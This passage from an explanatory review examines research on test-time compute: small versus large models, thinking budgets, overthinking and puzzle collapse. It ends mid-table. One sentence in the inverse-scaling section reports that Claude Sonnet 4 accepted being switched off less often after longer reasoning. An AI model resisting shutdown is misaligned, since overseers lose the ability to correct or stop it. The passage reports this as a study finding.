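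*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) covers both repeated attempts and longer chains by treating reasoning as a walk through a collection of learned skills. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the language model has some probability of selecting the right next skill and some probability of applying it successfully. In an idealised chain, it never loses progress, and a failed step only wastes time. The theory reproduces a pattern that experimenters often report, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the theory, the best strategy also depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the language model.

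In this set-up, a weak model needs far more extra compute to match a strong one through parallel attempts than through a longer chain. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and each step succeeds with probability 0.5 for the strong model and 0.05 for the weak one. In one long chain, the strong model needs 20 steps on average and the weak one needs 200, or ten times as many. If both are limited to attempts of ten steps, every step has to succeed. The strong model then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the weak model about once in ten trillion, so the weak model needs ten billion times as many attempts.

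The tenfold compute estimate assumes that the weak model doesn't build on its own mistakes or lose track of what it established earlier. A real model may do either, so the estimate favours long chains. It also assumes that the weak model has learned all ten skills. If its chance of applying one of them is zero, neither a longer chain nor another attempt will finish the task.

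## Experiments that match a small model with extra compute against a large one

Researchers can test whether test-time compute can replace training compute by letting a small model work longer until it and a large model have used the same amount of arithmetic, then comparing their scores. Snell and colleagues did this in 2024 with a Google model and competition mathematics, and several later studies build on their set-up. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as compute and on whether the large model may also work longer.

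### One answer from a model fourteen times larger

The small model was PaLM 2-S*, and the test was 500 questions from MATH. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it. Their results therefore come from a domain that favours test-time compute.

The researchers had PaLM 2-S* answer every question 2,048 times and sorted the questions by its success rate into five groups of equal size. "Hard" in this study therefore means hard for PaLM 2-S*, and a person or a larger model might find the same question easy. Within each group, the researchers looked for the best way to use a budget of up to 256 answers.

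Beam search, with the verifier guiding each step, did well at small budgets. At larger budgets it often did worse than the simpler method of using the verifier to choose among finished answers, because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Some of these ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others stopped after a step or two. Beam search got worse on the two easiest groups of problems as its budget grew, but it beat the simpler method on the third and fourth groups. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

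When the model revised its answers, with each attempt building on earlier ones, about 38% of correct answers turned into wrong ones at the next revision. Snell and colleagues therefore had a verifier or a vote pick from the whole series. The model did best on easy questions when it used its entire compute budget on one series of revisions, and on harder questions when it mixed fresh starts with revisions. By choosing the best mixture for each difficulty level, they matched the accuracy of 256 independent answers with about 64.

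In their main comparison, Snell and colleagues tested a small model with extra compute against a model with about 14 times as many parameters, pretrained on the same amount of text. The larger model answered each question once, choosing the most likely token at every step. On the easier groups of questions, the small model generally did better if developers did not plan to use it heavily. On the hardest group, the extra compute helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. They conclude that test-time and pretraining compute are not exchangeable one for one.

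The result on the hardest questions is partly due to the grouping, which put the questions that the small model almost always fails in the hardest fifth. Even a question that it failed all 2,048 times could have a success rate of about 0.0015, and at that rate 256 attempts with a perfect verifier would produce a correct answer about a third of the time. The larger model's better performance on these questions with a single answer is more informative.

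The comparison also leaves out some of the small model's compute. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to sort each question into its group, eight times the largest budget, and for simplicity did not count them. In the comparison with the larger model, they sorted questions using the correct answers, which would not be available for a new question. In their tests of search, sorting by the verifier's scores gave similar results, although some of the benefit disappeared at higher budgets. They also measure compute in answers from the small model and do not count the verifier's compute. If the verifier were as large as the model and read each token once, the total would be about double.

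### Why the verdict depends on how much people use the model

A larger model takes more compute to train and to run. To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues let the small model use, at test time, all the compute that the developer saved by not training the larger one. They use the standard approximations that pretraining takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text and that generation takes about 2 per parameter for each token generated. Let N be the number of parameters in the small model, P the number of pretraining tokens and T the number of tokens the model will generate for all its users if it answers each question once. The small model then uses 6NP + 2NT operations in total, and a model M times as large uses M(6NP + 2NT).

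If the small model multiplies its test-time compute by x, its total becomes 6NP + 2NTx. Setting the two totals equal and solving for x gives

x = M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = T/P.

R is the ratio of test-time tokens to pretraining tokens, so it rises with how much people will use the model. For M = 14 the formula becomes 14 + 39/R. The 14 accounts for the extra compute the larger model needs to answer, and 39/R is the pretraining compute saved by using the smaller model, spread over all the tokens users will request. Snell and colleagues compared the models at three values of R.

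| R | Allowance from cheaper answers | Allowance from cheaper pretraining | Total multiple of test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 14 | 244 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| 22 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose a developer pretrains on a trillion tokens and an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens. If R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, is 0.16, the model gives 320 million answers in its lifetime, and the small model can make about 258 attempts at each question before it uses more total compute than the larger one. At R = 22, the model gives 44 billion answers, so the pretraining compute saved per answer is tiny and the small model can make only about 16 attempts.

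The models' scores are the same in every row of the table. If the small model needs 100 times as much test-time compute to match the larger one, it uses less total compute only when R is below about 0.45. If it needs no more than 14 times as much, it uses less however many people use it. The formula gives the compute a match would take, but whether a match is possible depends on the scores. If the larger model scores above the small model's ceiling, the small one cannot match it at any R.

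A company that has already trained both models has already paid for pretraining, so the fair allowance for the small model is just 14 times. The larger model answered only once, so in terms of the two curves introduced earlier, all of Snell and colleagues' comparisons set the weaker model at a high budget against the stronger model at the lowest budget. They do not show whether the gap would reopen if the stronger model also received more compute.

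### A 1B model against a 405B model

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Shanghai, compared models much further apart in size. It tested small open models, using several search methods, against Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters that wrote one ordinary chain of thought per question. The test problems were the same 500 MATH questions, known as MATH-500, and AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder contest for strong school students.

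| Model | What it did | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B parameters | Search | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama, 1B parameters | Search, budget of 512 attempts | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 3B parameters | Search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama, 405B parameters | One answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | One answer | 76.8% | 13.3% |

With extra compute, the 1B model beat the 405B model on MATH-500, by four questions out of 500, but not on AIME24. The 3B model beat the 405B model on both tests, but on AIME24 it solved 9 problems out of 30 against 7. A model that solves a quarter of such problems on average would typically score two or three above or below that average by chance. The 1B model's AIME24 score also fell by two problems when its budget rose to 512. Two problems are too few to show that the 3B model is better than the 405B model on AIME24, or that extra compute made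 the 1B model worse.

The last row of the table shows another problem with the comparison. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on MATH-500 with a single answer than the 405B Llama did, though it is nearly sixty times smaller. Parameter count is a poor measure of skill at this kind of mathematics when the models come from different developers, so beating the 405B model on MATH-500 is easier than its size suggests.

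### How much of the shrinking gain comes from the benchmark

Liu and colleagues also report how much search improved models of different sizes on MATH-500. The relative gain falls from 154.6% for the 1B Llama to 9.5% for the 72B Qwen. They infer that test-time compute helps weak reasoners a lot and strong ones only a little, which would make it a substitute for ability. But the Qwen model scores 83.8% without search, so it could gain at most 19.3%, while the Llama model starts at 26.0% and could gain 285%. A fairer measure is the share of a model's failures that search removed, which can be calculated from the scores.

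| Model | One answer | With search | Relative gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 26.0% | 66.2% | 154.6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6% | 76.4% | 141.8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.4% | 85.6% | 57.4% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 91.0% | 18.5% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.4% | 90.6% | 10.0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 91.8% | 9.5% | 49% |

Measured by the share of failures removed, search helped the 72B model nearly as much as the 1B model. Most of the sixteenfold drop in relative gain therefore arises because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Among the Qwen models, the share of failures removed still falls from 68% at 1.5B to about half at 32B and 72B. That could mean that strong models benefit less, but Liu and colleagues found that the 72B model already answers 76.2% of the MATH-500 questions correctly in more than four out of five attempts, so only about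 120 questions leave it much room to improve.

All the Qwen models from 7B upwards finished between 90.6% and 91.8%. A 7B model with search may be as good as a 72B model with search at this kind of mathematics, or all the models may be limited by a shared obstacle, such as verifier mistakes or questions that they all get wrong. Harder questions would help to separate the two explanations. On AIME24, the 7B Qwen with search reached only 36.7%. As the budget grew, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose much faster than the score, and the verifier often failed to select correct answers that the model had produced.

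The Qwen results also include a comparison in which both models get extra compute. With search, the 1.5B model scored 85.6%, above the 72B model's 83.8% with a single answer. When the 72B model also used search, it led by about 6 points, down from 29 when both gave a single answer. This narrowing is at best weak evidence that test-time compute and size are substitutes, because the test was almost too easy for the larger model.

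### What the verifier adds to a small model

The verifier that guides a search can be much larger than the model generating the answers. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The best was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is 72 times the size of the 1B model in their paper's title. If the two were used together, the verifier held most of the system's parameters, and calling the whole a 1B system is misleading.

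The paper does not identify the verifier used for most of its scores. In the comparison of gains, the 7B Qwen's 91.0% matches its score elsewhere in the paper with the 72B verifier, which suggests that the gains rely on that verifier at least in part. The headline scores may come from a different verifier, because the 3B Llama scores 75.6% in the headline results and 78.2% in the comparison of gains.

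Liu and colleagues found that the 7B Qwen scored 88.0% on MATH-500 and 33.3% on AIME24 with a 7B verifier, and 91.0% and 36.7% with a 72B verifier. Most of its improvement over a single answer therefore did not require a verifier larger than itself. But even a 7B verifier is seven times the size of the 1B model, and a verifier's quality mattered more than its size. With some of the 7B and 8B verifiers, search gave the 8B Llama lower scores than a majority vote. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers being trained on examples from other models, so they score unfamiliar styles of answer inaccurately. One such verifier gave high scores to short answers that were wrong.

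Verifiers also use compute. According to Liu and colleagues, the 3B Llama used 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations at test time against 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model, so the small model would perform better with less compute. At 2 operations per parameter per token, however, the 3B model alone would need 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations to write about 51 million tokens, or 256 attempts of 400 tokens at each of 500 questions. The estimate therefore seems to leave out the verifier. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so a 7B verifier that read everything once would raise the total to about 1.0 × 10¹⁸, more than twice the 405B model's total. With a 72B verifier, it would be about 7.7 × 10¹⁸, or 18 times the 405B model's total.

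Their claim that small models cut total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 has a similar weakness. It adds pretraining compute to the compute for running the benchmark, but the benchmark accounts for only a few millionths of the 3B model's total. In Snell and colleagues' formula, R is almost zero, so the saving comes almost entirely from pretraining, which takes about 225 times less compute for the 3B model than for the 405B model. If a 72B verifier was pretrained on as much text as the 3B model, counting that compute would cut the saving to a factor of about nine.

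### Training the small model for repeated attempts

Both studies took models that developers had trained to answer questions once. A developer who expects users to draw many answers could train a different model from the start, and Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out what it should look like. They build on the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. For a fixed pretraining budget, the best single-answer model has about 20 training tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues add a term for the number of attempts, k:

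loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

The loss is the average of −log(pass@k), so it is low when at least one of the k attempts is likely to be right. The remaining letters are constants fitted to data. Pretraining compute is capped at 6ND, and test-time compute at 2Nk for each token of the answer. Under both caps, a model half the size can be trained on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts.

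In a second version, they model the success rates directly instead of through the loss. Questions differ in difficulty, so they assume the chance of success per attempt varies across questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The shape of the distribution depends on N and D, and it determines pass@k.

To fit the two versions, they used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They pretrained 21 of these themselves on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, a practice called overtraining. They tested the models on eight simple tasks, four of them existing benchmarks and four of them sets of short questions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The scores below are for the best overtrained model and the best model chosen in the usual way, with the same pretraining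 and test-time budgets.

| Task | Overtrained model, pass@k | Conventional model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M parameters) | 18.4% (901M) |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| SciQ, science questions | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

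The overtrained 37M model won on all eight tasks because it could make 27 attempts at this budget while the 901M model could make only one, and because it had been trained on about 115 billion tokens compared with about 5 billion. Both models had the same amount of training compute, so the result suggests that a smaller model trained on more tokens is the better choice if users will sample many answers. It doesn't show that extra attempts can make up for poor training. The result also held after Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three of the tasks, though the recommended degree of overtraining was somewhat lower. On SciQ, an 84M model scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for a conventional 347M model.

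These scores are pass@k, so they assume a perfect verifier. No such verifier is available at test time for fill-in-the-blank or science questions, and an imperfect one helps weak models least. Some of the scores are also close to zero. The recommendation for large models extrapolates by a factor of about 400,000, from pretraining runs of at most 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations to 10²⁵.

Although Roberts and colleagues describe their budgets as end-to-end, their equations cap pretraining and test-time compute separately. A developer can use the law to choose a model for two given budgets, but not to decide how to divide compute between them. That decision requires an estimate of how much people will use the model, which Snell and colleagues' formula includes.

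The two versions of the law also differ on whether each model has a ceiling. In the loss formula, the terms for model size and training text stay the same as k grows, so each model has a limit that more attempts cannot overcome. In the Beta version, pass@k approaches 100% for every model, however small. Roberts and colleagues fitted both to conventional models and used them to predict the overtrained ones, with average errors of 2.8% for the loss formula and 8.4% for the Beta version. Both versions point to heavy overtraining within the range tested, despite their opposite implications for unlimited attempts, so the experiment cannot show what unlimited attempts would achieve.

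### When both models may work longer

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at equal test-time compute, letting each make as many attempts as the budget allowed. With Llemma, a family of open models for mathematics, the 7B version was more accurate than the 34B version until it had made about 128 attempts, which used about as much compute as roughly 26 attempts by the larger model. After that, the 7B model's accuracy levelled off and the 34B model went ahead. Pythia models, another family, followed the same pattern on grade-school mathematics, where the best model size grew with the budget.

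This crossing is expected if small models have an accuracy ceiling under a given method. Wu and colleagues prove that accuracy under voting converges to a fixed limit as the number of attempts grows, even when a verifier weights the votes. The limit depends on the voting method as well as the model. The 7B model beat the 34B model at every budget when the 7B model used a tree search that Wu and colleagues designed and the 34B model used plain majority voting. They note that most users would use far fewer than 128 attempts per question, and for these users the small model was the better choice.

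For long chains of thought, a measure of compute should include the time spent reading memory. Before it writes each new token, a transformer has to read a stored record of all the earlier ones, and moving this record from memory to the processor takes time that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this time. Like the arithmetic of attention, the total time spent reading the record grows with the square of the chain's length. A smaller model does not have a proportionally smaller record. In Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models, doubling the number of parameters makes the record only about 1.18 times larger.

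Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that, by the usual count of arithmetic, 8,000 tokens from a 14B model take as much compute as 24,000 tokens from a 4B model. When reading the stored record of earlier tokens dominates, the 4B model can write only about 9,000 tokens with the same compute. The 14B model's record is about 1.35 times as large per token, and the compute needed to read it grows with the square of length, so the 4B model can write √1.35, or about 1.16, times as many tokens.

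They then let Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters think for different lengths on AIME24 and plotted accuracy against the computing resources used. When they counted only arithmetic, every size was the best choice at some resource level. When they also counted memory, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at low levels of accuracy. Only the 14B and 32B models made good use of chains of thought longer than 10,000 tokens. For the 1.7B and 4B models, switching to a larger model was better than lengthening a chain of fewer than 5,000 tokens. When they allowed repeated attempts and assumed a perfect verifier, a 14B model with few attempts also beat smaller models with many.

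Sadhukhan and colleagues conclude that it is more efficient to increase model size up to about 14B before adding more thinking. The threshold was 7B for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and going from 14B to 32B added only about 3 points on AIME24, roughly one problem. These estimates assume that a data centre serves many users at once on an Nvidia B200 chip, and the researchers say that small models may be better suited to a personal computer with limited memory. Small models also became competitive again over a wide range of compute budgets when the researchers used sparse attention, which lets a model consult only the most relevant parts of the preceding text. So the resources needed to replace size with thinking can change greatly without any change in what either model could eventually solve.

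Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) reported results more favorable to small models in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They tested 19 open models on five benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science, and let each model write one answer of up to the maximum length its design allowed. Models with 1B to 8B parameters often matched models with 30B or more while using fewer arithmetic operations. They count the arithmetic of attention but not the time needed to read the record from memory, which probably explains part of the disagreement with Sadhukhan and colleagues.

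The paper describes thinking as a resource that can substitute for size, but concludes that it cannot take a model past its own limits, because accuracy levelled off at high compute on every benchmark. The plateau is weak evidence for a ceiling in any one model. Most of the models contributed a single point per benchmark, so the curve runs through different models from different developers and years. It could flatten because the models that think longest are no better trained. The paper's more direct evidence is that 97% of the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. A reasoning model does not stop when a problem is too hard for it, so its longest reasoning chains are often its least useful.

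The models in these studies can all think before answering, but a developer could instead build a larger model that answers directly. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares these options for models that learn from a stronger model's answers. It reports that models trained on long reasoning beat direct models of the same size, but that no reasoning model matched a direct model trained with the same compute. The gap at equal training compute was smallest on open-ended questions. In open-ended mathematics, a 7B direct model performed about as well as a 1.5B reasoning model and took 1.6 times less compute to train. At test time, the reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of direct models of the same size, yet on open-ended tasks they came close to the best accuracy available for the compute they used, and sometimes reached it.

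## Experiments that vary how long one model thinks

Comparisons between models of different sizes often also vary the training text, developer and year of release, but giving one model 2,000 tokens to think and then 20,000 changes only the amount of thinking. This is close to the test Finney wanted to run on people, in which a fixed mind gets hard problems and more time. Running it on two models also shows whether the weaker one catches up with the stronger one or levels off below it.

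### How researchers set a thinking budget

A reasoning model stops thinking and starts writing its answer when it produces a special marker. Experimenters control the length of the chain of thought by interfering with that marker. In budget forcing, a method from *s1* (2025), the software adds the word "Wait" if the model is about to stop too early, and the model keeps thinking. When the budget runs out, the software inserts the marker, and the model has to answer.

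Commercial models offer less precise controls. Anthropic lets users cap the number of thinking tokens Claude uses, while OpenAI's o-series models offer low, medium and high effort. A model may not use its whole budget. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models and found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length of the reasoning, so they plotted scores against the number of tokens the models actually wrote.

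Budget forcing controls the length of thinking more firmly, but adding the word "Wait" makes a model continue past the point where it would have stopped. If its score then falls, the cause could be either the extra thinking or the interruption.

### What a logarithmic curve costs

In most of these experiments, the score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles, then flattens. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports an approximately logarithmic relationship for repeated attempts too, but adds that nobody has found a universal law. The methods work in different ways, and the results also depend on the difficulty of the questions, the accuracy of any feedback and the sampling settings.

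*s1* uses the average slope of the curve to measure how well a method uses extra thinking. It argues that a method whose score always rises would reach 100% on any benchmark. That is true if the score rises in a straight line, but a score can also keep rising towards a limit below 100%. Among the methods it tested, scores either flattened out or the method failed because the model reached its context limit or stopped responding to the control on thinking length.

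Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, report how much compute such a curve takes. They tested three small open models on AIME24 and AIME25, the 2024 and 2025 editions of a contest with 30 problems each year. The table gives the number of problems solved across both tests, out of 60.

| Thinking tokens per question | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
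|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| 6,000 | 33 | 27 | 24 |
| 12,000 | 36 | 31 | 26 |
| 20,000 | 38 | 34 | 26 |
| 24,000 | 38 | 34 | 22 |
| 24,000, split into three attempts and a summary | 46 | 37 | 22 |

Qwen3-4B solved 12 more problems with 20,000 tokens than with 2,000. A logarithmic curve through those two results predicts 28 solved problems at 6,000 tokens and 31 at 12,000, and the model solved 27 and 31.

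On this curve, solving each additional problem requires about 21% more tokens on every question. That is about 420 more tokens per question at 2,000 tokens and about 4,200 more at 20,000. If the curve continued, the model would need 200,000 tokens per question to solve 46 of the 60 problems and about 2.9 million to solve them all. Generating 2.9 million tokens at 50 tokens a second takes more than 16 hours. The compute would grow even faster than the token count, as it does for any very long chain.

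The table also shows roughly how many more tokens the smaller Qwen model needs to match the larger one. With 20,000 tokens, the 4B model solved 34 problems, about as many as the 8B model solved with 6,000. That is about three times as many tokens but somewhat less than twice the arithmetic, since each token from the 4B model takes about half as much. Over this range, longer thinking seems to substitute for a larger model. The 8B model's best score, 38, was higher than any the 4B model reached, but the 4B model's scores had not clearly leveled off.

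Iacobacci and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model at 8B, and it did much worse. It never solved more than 28 problems, and solved only 22 with the largest budget. Thinking longer did not make up for its disadvantage against a model of the same size with different training.

These counts are noisy enough that differences of three or four problems could arise by chance. The token counts are also approximate, because the paper describes the budget as a maximum in one place and a guaranteed minimum in another.

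### Plateaus that a different strategy raises

A score can stop rising because one long chain is a poor way to use the tokens. Iacobacci and colleagues tested this by dividing 24,000 tokens equally among four calls. The model made three separate attempts, then used the fourth call to read its answers and write a final one. Qwen3-8B solved 46 problems this way, eight more than with a single 24,000-token chain, and gained four on each test. Qwen3-4B gained three problems and the DeepSeek model none.

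So Qwen3-8B could do better than its plateau of 38. Some of the gain may be luck, because summarising was the best of several strategies the researchers tried. With a simple majority vote over three 8,000-token attempts, the three models solved 37, 36 and 25 problems, little better than with one chain. Iacobacci and colleagues suspect that the program that extracted and counted the answers sometimes failed because of formatting. Another possibility is that a model must be able to recognise a good answer to write a good summary, and that the weakest model could not.

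*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on a much larger scale, generating over thirty billion tokens with eight open models on AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The abstract gives the models' sizes as 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, but every model whose size the paper lists has at least 32 billion.

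They drew many answers to each question and took a vote among either the shortest few or the longest few. They also tried beam search, keeping the partial answers that the model itself rated most probable instead of using a verifier as Snell and colleagues did. Widening the beam used more compute but never helped. For DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two candidates, and for the other models it stayed level or declined. Searching harder for probable text does not correct answers that are probable but wrong.

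No strategy worked best for every model and every kind of problem. But when Agarwal and colleagues chose the best strategy for each type of model, performance kept rising with the compute budget. This agrees with the result for Qwen3-8B, whose performance rose past a plateau after a change of strategy.

Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of short and long chains suggests that models differ in how well they use longer chains. On the easier half of the problems, every model was right more often when its chain was shorter than usual. On the harder half, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time with long chains and 22% with short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right 48% of the time with long chains and 61% with short ones. Agarwal and colleagues call models like Qwen3-32B long-horizon and models like DeepSeek-R1 short-horizon, and they attribute the difference to the reinforcement-learning method each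 developer used.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests on six reasoning models, and the grouping is fragile. R1-32B, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, counts as long-horizon only because it scored 34% with long chains and 33% with short ones. The researchers also did not control chain length, so the comparison cannot show that a shorter limit would have produced better answers.

### When more thinking lowers the score

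Researchers first used "overthinking" to mean spending more tokens than a problem needs. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) describes this waste in models similar to o1 and presents a training method that removes some of it without lowering scores. Researchers later found that extra thinking can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was prompted to wait and think more whenever it was ready to answer. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average chain of thought grew from about 1,100 tokens to 15,980. Given that drop, this is a poor way to extend thinking, but nearly all of the thinking in the longest chains came after the model would have stopped by itself.

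Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for larger thinking budgets instead of forcing models to continue. They also designed tasks on which they expected longer thinking to reduce accuracy. In the simplest, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant probability statements or code, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly. With longer thinking, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code.

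The largest fall in accuracy came when the researchers set no budget. They drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. No such fall appeared when the researchers controlled the budget. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain the pattern, because all five answers are to the same question, but the model may have written more because it was already confused. On logic-grid puzzles, longer answers were also worse for all the models when the researchers set no budget, but the results were mixed when they set one.

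Gema and colleagues read the chains of thought to find out what went wrong. In the counting task, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Other questions resembled famous puzzles, including one worded like the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday. That question required only the number of rooms, but the models applied the paradox's complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant text, probably because this obscured the resemblance to the paradox.

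A third task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing the model 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely corrected this. More thinking also changed answers to questions with no correct answer. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%.

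The researchers chose these tasks because they expected longer thinking to lower accuracy, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, the same models stayed highly accurate as they thought for longer.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for a drop in accuracy on harder and more conventional tests. They used budget forcing to give two 32B models 500 to 16,000 tokens per question. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, R1-32B rose from 28.2% to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a decline of about half a problem. On graduate-level science questions, the score fell by 2.5 points between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens. The best budget also depended on difficulty, ranging from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest MATH-500 problems to about 7,500 for the hardest.

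Zhou and colleagues propose that a model with time left second-guesses answers that were already right. They examined 80 cases in which the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer, and in 16 it tried another method and made a mistake.

However, some of the study's numbers cannot be correct as described. With one fixed answer to each of 60 problems, every score must be a multiple of about 1.67 points, and the reported scores are not. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, R1-32B also reportedly changed 24 answers from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 55 problems out of 60, but the score fell by less than one point. The study is therefore weak evidence for a decline, although its flattening curve agrees with the other experiments.

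If a model's accuracy falls when it thinks for longer, its best achievable accuracy is unchanged, because a user can choose the thinking budget at which it does best. But the best budget varies from question to question and isn't known in advance. A system that thinks for a very long time therefore needs to judge when it has finished, and two models given the same amount of time may differ in how well they do that.

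### Puzzles that outgrow the budget

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested what happens as one kind of problem gets steadily harder, which benchmarks with a fixed set of questions cannot show. It used four puzzles that could be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river under certain rules, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move.

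"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is based on. Each model could use up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models were more accurate. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both, even when they were given the same total number of tokens, spread over repeated attempts.

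Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to use fewer tokens, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues regard this as a limit on how far thinking can scale with difficulty. If so, thinking lets a model solve larger puzzles, but each model still has a maximum size it can solve.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month and disputes this interpretation. One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check its objections. It first argues that the models ran out of room to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the researchers asked for the moves in full. If each move takes ten tokens, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and thirteen need about 82,000, which does not. A model could apply the method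 perfectly and still fail at thirteen disks. On this view, the models used fewer tokens because they had some awareness of their own limits.

The reply also argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, so models could only fail them. The river puzzle can be unsolvable because the boat holds at most three people, however many pairs have to cross. The reply also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, while a river crossing may take few moves and still require a search.

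These objections weaken the claim that the models cannot reason beyond a certain point, especially the evidence from the Tower of Hanoi. They apply less to the checkers puzzle, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. Even with 20 of each, that is only 440 moves, which take far fewer than 64,000 tokens to list. Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse on different puzzles, so the output limit probably doesn't explain all of it.

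The output limit constrains anyone who uses the model, whatever it implies about reasoning. As the theory of chains of thought predicts, a cap on tokens also limits which problems a model can work through in writing. In Vinge's terms, the cap restricts how long the model can think and is little evidence about the quality of its mind.

A more recent test, in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026), separates the two better because the answer is a single word. The model reads shuffled statements about the order of people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Jiang and Zhai repeatedly doubled the number of people, from 4 to 1,024. They also wrote a second version of each problem, replacing some statements with equivalent ones such as "Bob is behind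 Amy". Guessing would be right half the time.

They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows its accuracy on 200 problems at each size and its average accuracy across sizes up to 1,024.

| Effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original wording | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original wording | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
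| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
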